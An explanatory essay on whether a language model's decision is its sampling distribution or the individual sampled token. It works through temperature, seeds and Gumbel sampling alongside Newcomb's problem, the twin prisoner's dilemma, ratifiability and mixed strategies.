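# Whether a Language Model's Sampling Distribution or Its Individual Samples Make the Decision

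## How does a language model come to take one action?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, a random draw picks one piece, and the program repeats the step with that piece added. Chatbots work this way, and so do the agents that companies build on the same models to write code or handle refunds. When such a system answers "cooperate" or issues a refund, the action depends on both the probabilities the model computed and the draw a random number generator made.

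A model's *sampling distribution*, or policy, is the probability it assigns to each possible action in a given context and at given settings. A *sample*, or act, is the one action drawn from that distribution. For most purposes, nobody needs to settle which of the two is the decision. It matters a good deal in some puzzles in decision theory, the study of rational choice, because someone else's behaviour in them depends on what the agent is disposed to do. For example, a predictor may have already forecast the agent's choice, or an exact copy of the agent may face the same choice.

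### From text to logits

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The context is the model's input at a given moment: the user's question, any instructions from the operator, and whatever the model has already written. The weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and don't change when people use the model.

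Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a single step in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run. The network turns the whole context into one list of numbers, the hidden vector. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, set during training. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a small constant that belongs to the token. The result is the token's raw score, called its *logit*. In their toy example of a customer-service agent, the hidden vector is (1.0, 0.5). The token for looking up the order has the list (2.0, 1.0) and no constant, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The token for denying the request has the list (−1.0, 0.0) and a logit of −1.0.

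Nothing in this is random. The same weights, the same context and the same numerical conditions give the same logits every time.

### Temperature

Logits can be negative and they don't add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. Write z(a) for the logit of action a and T for the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can set:

p(a) = exp(z(a)/T) ÷ Σ exp(z(b)/T)

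The sum runs over every available action b, including a itself.

Suppose someone asks a model whether to take one box or two. The model answers with a single token, and every token other than "one" and "two" has a negligible chance. The logit of "one" is higher than that of "two" by exactly 1. The logits could be 1 and 0 or 41 and 40, since a shared amount cancels out of the fraction. At temperature T, the probability of "one" is then 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1/T)).

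| Temperature | "one" | "two" |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| T = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| T approaching 0 | 1 | 0 |

Temperature changes the probability of each action but never which action ranks first. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, so with more than two actions the top-ranked action can fall below half. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, which has four candidate actions, looking up the order has probability 0.869 at T = 0.5, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.453 at T = 2.

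At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs treat that setting as a special case and output the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. The two procedures differ when two tokens tie for the highest logit. The formula approaches an even split between them as T approaches 0, while a greedy program typically picks whichever comes first in the vocabulary.

Operators can also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as are needed to reach a total probability of p. If p is 0.7 in the example, "one" reaches the total alone with 0.73, so the probability of two-boxing drops from 27% to zero, even though the weights and the question are unchanged. The sampling distribution therefore depends on the settings as well as the model, and someone other than the model usually chooses those settings.

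### The seed

The program needs a random number to pick one token from the probabilities. In a common method that Hydari and Iqbal describe, the program lays the probabilities end to end along the line from 0 to 1, so that "one" covers 0 to 0.73 and "two" covers the rest. It then draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose stretch contains that number. A draw of 0.40 gives one box and a draw of 0.90 gives two.

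The number comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm that starts from a value called the *seed* and produces a sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that sampling with the same probabilities and seed therefore always yields the same token.

The output of a single run can be correctly described as a sample from a distribution until the seed is fixed, and as a deterministic function of its inputs once the seed, weights, context, settings and numerical environment are all fixed. Hydari and Iqbal compare this to a Monte Carlo simulation, which people describe in terms of probability although anyone with the seed can replay it exactly.

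In real deployments, the same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which the company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open-weight model. The runs should all have produced the same text, but they produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the logits. When the company switched to routines that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. Rounding of this kind can change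 a greedy choice only where two logits are very close, so it would not affect a choice with a gap of 1, but it can change a word early in a long text and so change everything after it.

Outside researchers often cannot control a model's sampling settings, so they can do little more than collect samples. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tried to run 205 models at temperature 0 and found that 33 offered no temperature control, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward. Another 25 did not accept a seed.

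The two-token example also leaves out the *reasoning trace*, a stretch of text that current models usually sample before stating the answer. The model draws each token separately and adds it to the context for the next, so temperature affects every token in the trace as well as the answer. The probability of one-boxing is then the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in "one". Nobody can compute that sum directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 continuations that are only 20 tokens long. People estimate it by running the model many times and counting how often it answers "one".

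### The same draw as a contest of noisy scores

There is a second way to describe the draw, and it separates the model's contribution from the generator's more cleanly. Take each action's logit divided by T. Add to each a random number g(a) of its own. Output the action with the highest total:

action = whichever a has the largest z(a)/T + g(a)

A sampler can choose a token by adding a random number g to each token's logit and taking the token with the largest sum. If the g's are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used in the statistics of extreme values, this method gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Researchers call it the *Gumbel-max trick*. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) describes generating each g by drawing U uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking −log(−log U).

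With two actions, "one" is chosen when its lead of 1/T exceeds the noise on "two" minus the noise on "one". The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers follows the logistic distribution, so it is below any value x with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)). Setting x = 1/T gives the formula in the previous table. Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so at T = 1 the lead is smaller than the typical noise, and "two" is still chosen 27 times in 100.

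Suppose the noise comes out as 0.2 for "one" and 1.5 for "two". At T = 1 the totals are 1.2 and 1.5, so the model takes two boxes. At T = 0.5 the head start for "one" doubles from 1 to 2, the totals become 2.2 and 1.5, and the model now takes one box with the same noise. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the general version, which scales the noise instead of the logits. Dividing the logits by T and multiplying the noise by T pick the same winner, so one can think of temperature as setting the size of the noise.

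The weights and context determine the logits, the operator sets T, and the random number generator produces the g's. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, rewrite an entire language model this way and point out that the text is deterministic given the noise. The noise can also be stored and reused. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, start from a student's essay, work out noise values that would have led a model to write that exact essay, and reuse them while prompting the model for a better-scoring essay. In their tests, the result stays closer to the student's text than the result of simple prompting does.

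The idea of giving each option a score plus a random disturbance goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 used it to model human judgement. In his model, the strength of each option fluctuates, and the strongest at that moment wins. This does not show that a language model "felt more like" two-boxing on the run where two-boxing won. Ravfogel and colleagues say they chose their mechanism on precedent, and that different mechanisms can agree on every probability while disagreeing about what *would* have happened had the language model been different.

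Three actions A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the number line gives C for a draw of 0.65. If A's logit rises until A has probability 0.5, the probabilities of B and C shrink in proportion, B's interval moves to cover 0.50 to 0.71, and the same draw gives B. Under the Gumbel description this switch cannot happen, because raising A's logit can only change the outcome to A. The two descriptions agree when there are only two actions, as in the puzzles that follow.

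### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these puzzles, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a highly reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

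| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The agent's choice can't change whether the million is already in the box. If c is the agent's credence that it is, one-boxing is worth c × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so two-boxing is better for every value of c.

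*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news, weighting each outcome by its probability *given* the act. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calculates that with a predictor who is right only 75% of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

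The standard complaint against causal decision theory (CDT) is that one-boxers end up rich in Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who finds the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis, one of the best-known defenders of CDT, traces the split to the kind of conditional each side relies on. One-boxers are moved by "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers like Lewis hold that the agent never had a choice between getting the million and going without it.

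Both theories evaluate an act at the moment of choice. The *ex ante optimal policy* is instead the one the agent would have committed to before the problem began. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to one-box, though Cooper and colleagues note that this can depend on how the predictor works and how early the agent commits. If the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth, a causal theorist committing at any later time would still prefer two boxes. Cooper and colleagues therefore use the evidential notion of "optimal", under which one-boxing is optimal regardless. Ex ante optimality and EDT agree here, but they can differ when the agent learns something before acting. If both boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million, EDT recommends taking both, although the agent would have wanted to commit to taking one.

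The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some causal theorists accept that a rational person who foresaw Newcomb's problem would cultivate a disposition to one-box, yet still call the act of one-boxing irrational. A disposition is rather vague in a human being, but a language model has something quite close to one that can be written as a number, the probability that it one-boxes.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

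In a prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Here each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. In the *twin* version, the players are exact copies of each other.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

CDT defects because its choice can't affect the copy's, and defecting gains 1 whatever the copy does. EDT cooperates because cooperating is strong evidence that the copy also cooperates, and mutual cooperation yields 1 while mutual defection yields 0.

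Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same problem. The best way to predict someone is to build a replica, put it in the same predicament and watch what it does, and a fellow prisoner is a kind of replica. The replica could be "a pattern of bits in a computer". He also worked out how accurate the replica must be before EDT and CDT recommend different acts. The average chance of a match must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the sure gain from the selfish act divided by the value of the other party's favour. With Newcomb's sums, the threshold is 50.05%, barely better than chance. With the payoffs in the table, the sure gain is 1 and the copy's cooperation is worth 2, so the threshold is 75%.

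Suppose one player cooperates with probability p and the other, drawing independently, with probability q. The first player's expected payoff is 2q − p. A causal decision theorist holds q fixed and sets p to 0. But if the other player is a copy, it has the same sampling distribution, so q = p and the expected payoff is p. The best policy to commit to ex ante is therefore to always cooperate.

Lewis noted in a footnote that if both players are apt to choose at random, the theories no longer clash and it is rational to defect on any view. This is awkward for language models, because two runs of one model with different seeds are perfect replicas in their weights and context but still choose at random.

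Researchers now test models on these puzzles. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses a set of multiple-choice questions that includes a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, and measures how similar two models are by how often their answers match. Two models answering at random would match about 34.1% of the time. A model that gives one answer with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.27 matches itself across two independent draws about 61% of the time. Whether that makes it a poor copy of itself depends on whether one thinks a copy must share the model's probabilities or its individual answers.

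### Seventy-three runs in a hundred

Let the model with the one-logit lead face Newcomb's problem a hundred times at T = 1, each time in a fresh conversation with the same wording and a new seed. It takes one box in 73 runs and both in 27. (Someone who saw only the count could place its true probability within about nine points either way.)

The model could be called a one-boxer, because "One" has the higher logit and the model would one-box every time at temperature 0. It could also be called a randomiser, a single agent whose policy is to one-box with probability 0.73 and who followed that policy in all hundred runs, including the 27 in which it two-boxed. Or each run could be considered a separate agent with its own seed and its own act, which gives 73 one-boxers and 27 two-boxers. A causal decision theorist who grades acts would pass the 27 two-boxing runs, and an evidential one would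 pass the 73 one-boxing runs. Anyone who grades the policy against the ex ante optimum must give all hundred runs the same mark, because they all came from the same policy.

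## Is the decision the distribution or the action drawn from it?

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), settle the question by definition. They call the policy the agent's "decision" and the action sampled from it the "act". They needed both words because, in the environments they study, the reward can depend directly on the probabilities with which the agent chooses, as well as on the situation and the action taken. In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the reward depends only on the situation and the action.

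Their example is the self-driving car. Suppose each car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random every morning, and other drivers can't tell which. On careful days the cars have fewer accidents and slightly longer trips, so careful driving looks better. Now suppose every car is always careful and other drivers know it. Some of them cut the cars off and refuse them right of way, trips get much longer, and part of the safety gain disappears. The same careful driving has different results depending on how the cars usually drive.

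In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. One-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, so the policy averages p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5p. For the model that one-boxes 73% of the time, one-boxing is worth 7.3, two-boxing 12.3 and the policy 8.65. Two-boxing is the better act for every value of p, but the best policy is to always one-box, which is worth 10.

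### Ratifiability

Bell and colleagues took their two words from ratificationism, a position in decision theory that separates deciding to do something from doing it. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed the standard form of EDT, introduced the idea in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) so that evidential theorists could take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An act passes his test if it would still look best to the agent once the agent had finally decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, shortens this to "optimal if chosen" and gives an exact version. Here U(B | A) is the expected payoff of act B, calculated with the beliefs the agent would have if it were going to do A. Act A is *ratifiable* if U(A | A) is at least as large as U(B | A) for every available act B.

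With a predictor who is right 99% of the time and the usual sums, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing the agent will take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Supposing the agent will take both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent who settles on one box believes the opaque box probably contains the million, and given that belief it would do better to take both boxes. An agent who settles on both boxes believes the opaque box is probably empty, and taking both is still better by $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore the only act that is still best once the agent has settled on it.

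In Jeffrey's version, a decision specifies an act, and the act fails to follow only when something goes wrong in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a flooded road. Driving through the water may be the quickest way home, so the act has high expected utility, but the decision to drive through may have low expected utility because the water may swamp the car before it gets across. For a language model, the decision and the act routinely differ without any such failure. A policy of one-boxing with probability 0.73 doesn't specify an act, and nothing has gone wrong in the runs that end in two boxes. When Bell and colleagues call such a policy a decision, they stretch Jeffrey's term to cover something a person seldom has.

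The test also applies to policies. A *ratifiable policy* gives positive probability only to actions that are best given that policy. Two-boxing beats one-boxing by the same amount under every policy, so any policy that gives one-boxing positive probability fails. That includes the 73% policy and the policy of always one-boxing, even though the latter is the best policy ex ante.

Bell and colleagues also define weak ratifiability, which compares only the actions a policy takes. A policy that always takes the same action passes automatically, so always one-boxing is weakly ratifiable. The 73% policy fails even this test, because the two actions it takes differ in value by 5. If a model sometimes one-boxes and sometimes two-boxes, its policy is not ratifiable in either sense.

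A ratifiable policy isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent who draws from the same policy. Each player gets 2 if both pick *a*, 1 if both pick *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always picking *a*, always picking *b*, and picking *a* with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, but their expected payoffs are 2, 1 and 2/3, respectively.

The best policy can also fail, as in one of Bell and colleagues' examples. An agent has two actions, and the reward for the first is always exactly 1 higher than for the second. Both rewards fall by 100 times the square of the difference between the agent's probability of taking the first action and one half. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505 and averages about 0.5. Nearly half of its draws are therefore the worse action, which anyone grading individual actions would mark as a mistake,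 but an agent that always took the better action would average −24.

### Deliberation that ends in probabilities

In some problems no single act is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, a puzzle from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man knows that Death has already chosen which city to search tonight, based on a good prediction of where he will be. The man can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and whichever he settles on, he has evidence that he would be safer in the other.

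Some philosophers describe deliberation here as a process that changes the agent's probabilities for its own acts. In a lopsided version from Bell and colleagues, avoiding Death is worth 10, meeting him in Damascus 0 and meeting him in Aleppo 5. Death goes to Aleppo with the same probability as the man does. If that probability is 50%, Aleppo is worth 7.5 to the man and Damascus 5, so he becomes more likely to choose Aleppo. If it is 80%, Aleppo is worth 6 and Damascus 8, so he becomes less likely to choose Aleppo. At two-thirds, both are worth about 6.7 and he has no reason to shift either way. Going to Aleppo with probability two-thirds is also the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

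Skyrms and the philosopher Ellery Eells studied processes of this kind, and Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later argued that in some problems rational deliberation stops at the distribution. The man still has to end up in one city, and once there he will wish he had gone to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arntzenius holds that this regret counts against the rationality of the act, and Joyce denies it. On Arntzenius's view, then, an agent can reach the right distribution, and regret will still count against the rationality of whichever action is drawn from it.

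Arntzenius (2007) bases his view in *No Regrets* on a maxim he takes from an Edith Piaf song, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He uses it against EDT. Mary may take box A alone or take it together with box B, which holds $1. A holds $10 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time predicted she would take A alone, and otherwise nothing. EDT therefore values A alone at $9 and both boxes at $2. Mary types in her choice, and before it takes effect she sees what the boxes hold. Whatever she sees, she will prefer both boxes, which give her $1 rather than nothing if A is empty and $11 rather than $10 if it is full. She knows this before she chooses, so if she follows EDT and takes A alone, she can foresee regretting it.

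The maxim gives a different result for policies. Someone with a policy of two-boxing can foresee regretting it, since she will find box A empty nine times in ten. So we can't use the maxim to decide whether the decision is the distribution or the draw, because we need to know that before we can apply it. Arntzenius treats the act as the thing to regret, and he dismisses the complaint that causal theorists end up poorer.

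Other philosophers deny that deliberation can end in a distribution. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood hold that deliberation should settle on an option. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015), Plommer argues that Arntzenius's proposal, which David Wallace also defended, relies on a wrong way of calculating expected utilities in many of the disputed cases. Plommer tentatively sides with Joyce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as open whether adopting a mixture resolves a decision problem and whether an act that results from a mixture is rational if the act itself isn't ratifiable.

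A language model with a sampler attached differs from the agent these theories describe. The probabilities in the theories are beliefs, such as how likely the man thinks he is to go to Aleppo. Isaac Levi objected that a deliberating agent has no such beliefs, because deliberation crowds out prediction, and Joyce replied that she may well have them. A language model's 0.73 is the rate at which the program outputs "one", whether or not the model has any belief about what it will output. Training on human text first shaped these numbers as forecasts of the next word, but when a sampler draws from them, they become the chances of each word being output.

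The 73% one-boxer also differs from an agent whose deliberation has settled on a mixture of acts, because for that agent the acts have equal expected utility. Skyrms illustrates this with a Mean Demon, who punishes whichever act he foresaw, by 50 for the first and 100 for the second. The one stable state of belief gives the first act a probability of two-thirds and the second one-third. Both acts then maximise expected utility, so knowing that she will maximise doesn't tell the agent which one she will choose. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist expects $1,000 more from two-boxing whatever probabilities she assigns to the two acts, so this kind of deliberation would have moved the model to two boxes. Its mixture must have come from somewhere else.

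### What a mixed strategy is

Game theorists call a probability distribution over acts a *mixed strategy*, and they have argued about such distributions for longer than philosophers of decision have. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they don't. In equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half. Ariel Rubinstein's *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991) discusses several accounts of what that probability refers to, which are worth applying to a language model because a program explicitly computes its probabilities.

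On the literal account, the player flips the coin, which is sensible against an opponent who is good at guessing. Rubinstein doubted that people often do this, since they like to have a reason for each thing they choose. A language model fits this account better than a person does, because it has an actual randomising device with exact probabilities. But a player who flips a coin has picked the odds because they serve her, whereas nobody picked the model's probability of 0.73. It resulted from a one-logit gap and a temperature of 1, and it would have been 0.88 if an operator had set the temperature to 0.5.

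On another account, the probabilities are other people's beliefs about what someone will do. Skyrms describes a model by the game theorist Robert Aumann in which each player receives some private information and then settles on one definite act. The act is uncertain to the others because they haven't seen that information. Onlookers to a language model are in a similar position. Someone who has the seed knows what the answer will be, while someone who doesn't should expect "one" with probability 0.73. But an onlooker without the seed who expects "one" half the time is wrong about the language model, so the 0.73 must be more than a summary of what onlookers believe.

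John Harsanyi (1973) supposed that each player's payoffs vary a little from one occasion to the next in ways only that player can see. Each player always does what is best for him given his own variation, but looks random to everyone else. As the variations shrink, the frequencies of the players' actions approach the mixed equilibrium. This is close to the noisy-score description of sampling, except that Harsanyi's variations are part of what the player wants, so they give him a reason for what he does. The sampler's noise does not depend on the question, and the same seed would produce the same noise for a different one.

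A reasoning trace makes Harsanyi's account more plausible. Sampling noise in an early word can change the rest of the trace, so a run that ends in two-boxing may contain an argument for it that a one-boxing run never produced. Each run then has a private consideration that the seed helped select.

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, John Nash interpreted mixed strategies without assuming that individuals randomise. Large populations play the game, each member always takes the same action, and the mixed strategy gives the share who take each action. The split of 73 one-boxing runs and 27 two-boxing runs fits this interpretation, but the runs, unlike Nash's individuals, are not of two types before the draw. If someone repeats one of the 27 two-boxing runs with a new seed, it one-boxes with probability 0.73, the same as all the others.

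So the literal account fits best, except that the model, unlike the coin-flipper, may never have chosen to randomise.

### The rule and the decision as separate nodes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) offers a way to distinguish the distribution from the action drawn from it. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. *Intervening* on a node means setting its value, which cuts the arrows leading into it. *Conditioning* on a node means learning its value, which leaves the arrows in place and can tell you about the node's causes.

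A mechanised graph adds a mechanism node for each ordinary node, and its value fixes that ordinary node's probability distribution. The mechanism of a decision is the *decision rule*. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule has an arrow to the decision and another to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor bases its forecast on what the agent is like. The decision and the prediction both have arrows to the payoff, but there is no arrow from the decision to the prediction.

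For a language model in a given context, the sampling distribution is the value of the decision-rule node and the sample is the value of the decision node. The decision theories differ in which of these nodes they pick and what they do to it.

| Theory | What it does | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the decision | One box | Both | Cooperate |
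| CDT | Intervenes on the decision | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional decision theory (FDT) | Intervenes on the rule, copies included | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An evidential agent one-boxes because its decision is evidence about its rule, and so about the forecast. A causal agent intervenes on the decision, which removes the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision is no longer evidence about the forecast. An agent that intervenes on the rule changes both the decision and the forecast.

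An "updateless" agent picks a rule without first taking its observations into account. This matters when both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent whose rule is to take both boxes when it sees the million will rarely see it. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that such an agent would win $11,000 on average, while one committed to leaving the $1,000 behind would win about $990,000.

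The table shows that choosing the rule isn't enough to make an agent cooperate with its copy. Cooperation also depends on what "changing my rule" means. If it means changing how one copy of a program runs, the other copy carries on as before, and the updateless causal agent defects. If it means changing how the program runs everywhere, both copies change. *Functional decision theory* uses the second meaning. MacDermott and colleagues criticize it because nobody has a formal account of how an agent could find out, even in principle, what such a change would bring about.

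Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, gives the example of two calculators. Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers, with no contact between them, each build a machine that multiplies, and each enter 758439 and 990452. Neither machine affects the other, but if you see that the third digit on one is odd, you know that the third digit on the other is odd too. To account for this, Altair adds a node to the causal graph for the abstract result of the calculation, with an arrow to each machine. In the same way, all the copies of an agent share one node for the output of their common algorithm.

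The answer functional decision theory (FDT) gives for a language model depends on where the algorithm stops. If it stops at the softmax, its output is a whole distribution, which two copies in the same context share, up to rounding, before any token is drawn. If the algorithm includes the sampler, its output is a single token and the seed is one of its inputs. Two runs with different seeds are then like two calculators given different numbers to multiply, so they need not agree. FDT therefore favours the distribution only if one has already decided to leave the seed out. The answer also depends on the version of FDT. MacDermott and colleagues note that FDT as its inventors presented it selects the action the rule gives for the current observation. They simplify the theory by letting it select the whole rule.

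They handle randomising agents similarly, assuming deterministic rules and saying that one can model a random policy by letting the agent observe a source of randomness before it decides. This fits a person who looks at a coin and then acts on it, but a language model never sees its random number, which the program uses only after the model has computed the logits. If one modelled it this way anyway, the rule would be a function from random numbers to acts, and two samplers with identical probabilities, such as the number line and the Gumbel method, could count as different rules. It's simpler to let the rule be the distribution itself, which the general definition of a mechanism already allows.

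### The case for the distribution

Suppose a model is given Newcomb's problem a hundred times with the same weights, context and settings, and answers in one token with no reasoning trace. The distribution is the same in every run, and a run that one-boxes is identical to a run that two-boxes until the token is drawn. They differ only because of a random number, which was never one of the model's reasons. If they were different decisions, two agents with the same information, values and reasoning would have decided differently only because the sampler drew different random numbers.

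A claim about what a model is like also covers occasions that haven't happened. One cooperative answer therefore doesn't show that a model cooperates with its copies, just as one head doesn't show that a coin is fair.

The causal graph gives a stronger argument. An agent's act is evidence about the prediction only because it is evidence about the agent's rule. If the agent is already certain that it one-boxes with probability 0.73, and the predictor doesn't know the seed, seeing which act was drawn tells the agent nothing more about the prediction. Even an evidential agent would then prefer to take both boxes for the extra thousand dollars. So in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's disposition matters, the act matters to the prediction only as evidence about the distribution. MacDermott and colleagues reach a related conclusion about how to state such problems. If the predictor in the transparent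 version forecasts the act itself, an agent can make every forecast false by taking one box only if the million is missing. The problem becomes consistent if the prediction depends on the rule.

Those who think the sampled action is the decision can reply that a model has a distribution for every context anyone could type, including billions that nobody ever will. It would be odd to say that the model has already decided what to do in all of them. The usual answer is that a decision happens when the context arrives and the network computes its numbers. But the distribution also depends on sampling settings, so an operator could change the model's decision by lowering the temperature, even though the model stayed the same.

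### The case for the sample

Ordinarily, only the action has effects. If a customer-service agent had a 27% chance of refusing a refund but granted it, the customer has the money and the chance of refusal did not affect her. Decision theory traditionally evaluates what an agent does in the circumstances it is in, and causal theorists have a principled version of this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls conditional rationality. This means judging whether the act is right given the agent's situation, including any earlier mistakes that led to it. A bad disposition might be one of those mistakes, and a run with a bad disposition can still do the right thing.

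If the model reasons before answering, the sample also contains all the text that looks like deliberation. Only an individual run weighs one box against two in particular words and reaches an answer. Ahmed and Wedgwood's complaint applies here, since an agent with a 73% chance of doing one thing and a 27% chance of doing another sounds like one that hasn't made up its mind. The seed isn't among the model's reasons, which can also support treating the sample as the decision. It's fair to credit or blame a player for a mixture she adopts by flipping a coin on purpose, but a model that never set out to randomise hasn't adopted one, so its answer is the only thing left to call its choice.

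Those who think the distribution is the decision reply that it has effects of its own, apart from those of the action drawn from it. In Bell and colleagues' environments, the payoff depends directly on the policy. For example, other drivers treat a careful car according to how such cars usually behave, whatever this car does today.

A defender of the sample can reply that the other drivers learned how such cars behave from individual drives, either ones they encountered or ones they read about. Bell and colleagues remark that extracting an agent's exact probabilities may not be feasible even with its source code, though one can always estimate them by sampling. When a model writes a reasoning trace first, even its developer has to run it repeatedly and count the outcomes. On this account, a distribution affects the world only through samples.

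In Newcomb's problem, the predictor usually sees samples other than the one later drawn when the model is offered the boxes. Suppose it runs the model a thousand times, gets the answer "one" 730 times and fills the box accordingly. Those runs are evidence about the later run only because all the runs, including that one, come from the same distribution.

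## How does a Newcomb predictor treat an agent that randomises?

In a note to his 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to consciously randomise your choice. His examples were flipping a coin and choosing according to whether the next object you happen to see is blue.

It isn't obvious whether this clause covers a language model. When a model one-boxes with probability 0.73, a random number determines the answer, but the operator chose the temperature and the model never sees the number. In both of Nozick's examples, a person decides to hand the choice over to something else. That thing needn't be unpredictable, since a predictor this good might well know what colour the next object will be. If the decision to hand over the choice is what matters, the clause covers a model that writes "I'll pick at random" in its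 reasoning trace and then calls a random-number tool, but not a model that merely has a sampler attached.

A stricter reading applies the clause to every probability other than 0 or 1. The softmax function gives every action some probability at any positive temperature. At temperature 1, a model that favours one-boxing by 20 logits two-boxes about twice in a billion runs, and on this reading the predictor would still leave the box empty.

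If the clause doesn't cover sampled models, Nozick's note leaves open what the being does when it meets one. That depends on what the being can see.

### Five predictors

Write p for the probability that the model takes one box. The model gets whatever is in the opaque box whether it takes one box or two, and two-boxing adds $1,000. Its expected payoff is therefore

1,000,000 × (the chance that the box is full) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

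The predictors below differ only in the chance that they fill the box.

A *seed-holder* is a predictor that has the model's weights, context, sampling settings and random seed. It runs the model in advance to get the answer the model will give, and fills the box if that answer is "one". The chance that the box is full is p, the model's probability of answering "one".

A *re-runner* has everything except the seed. It runs the model once with its own seed and fills the box if that run one-boxes. The probability that the box is full is again p.

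A *threshold predictor* works out p itself and fills the box whenever p is above one half.

A *majority predictor* runs the model three times with its own seeds and fills the box if at least two runs one-box. It fills the box with probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is the probability that the model one-boxes on a single run.

A *strict Nozick predictor* leaves the box empty for any model that randomises at all, and fills it only if p is exactly 1.

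| Predictor | Expected payoff at p = 0.73 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-holder | $730,270 | p = 1, worth $1,000,000 |
| Re-runner | $730,270 | p = 1, worth $1,000,000 |
| Threshold | $1,000,270 | None; payoffs approach $1,000,500 |
| Majority of three | $820,936 | p ≈ 0.9998, worth $1,000,000.08 |
| Strict Nozick | $270 | p = 1, worth $1,000,000 |

All five predictors pay $1,000,000 to a model that always one-boxes and $1,000 to a model that always two-boxes. Their payouts differ only for models that sometimes do each. The same model, with the same weights and temperature, can have an expected payoff anywhere from $270 to $1,000,270, depending on the predictor.

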